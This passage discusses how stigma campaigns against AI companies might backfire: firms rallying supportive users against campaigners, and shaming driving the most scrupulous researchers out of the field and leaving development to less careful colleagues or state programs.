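Companies can also redirect a stigma at their accusers. *Turning the tables on the stigmatizers in the digital age*, published in the Journal of Management Studies, describes how organizations do this with the help of supportive audiences, often online. An AI company with many millions of users could find such an audience among them, especially if they think campaigners want to take away a tool they rely on.

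Over time, shaming researchers would also change who works on AI. Miller observes that people in long-stigmatized fields tend to be unusually stubborn and independent, because the others have left. If that happened in AI, the most scrupulous researchers might leave first and hand development to colleagues who care less about criticism. A government that considered the technology essential to its security could then hire those who remained. A campaign that had targeted private companies to avoid provoking national pride would then face a state program.
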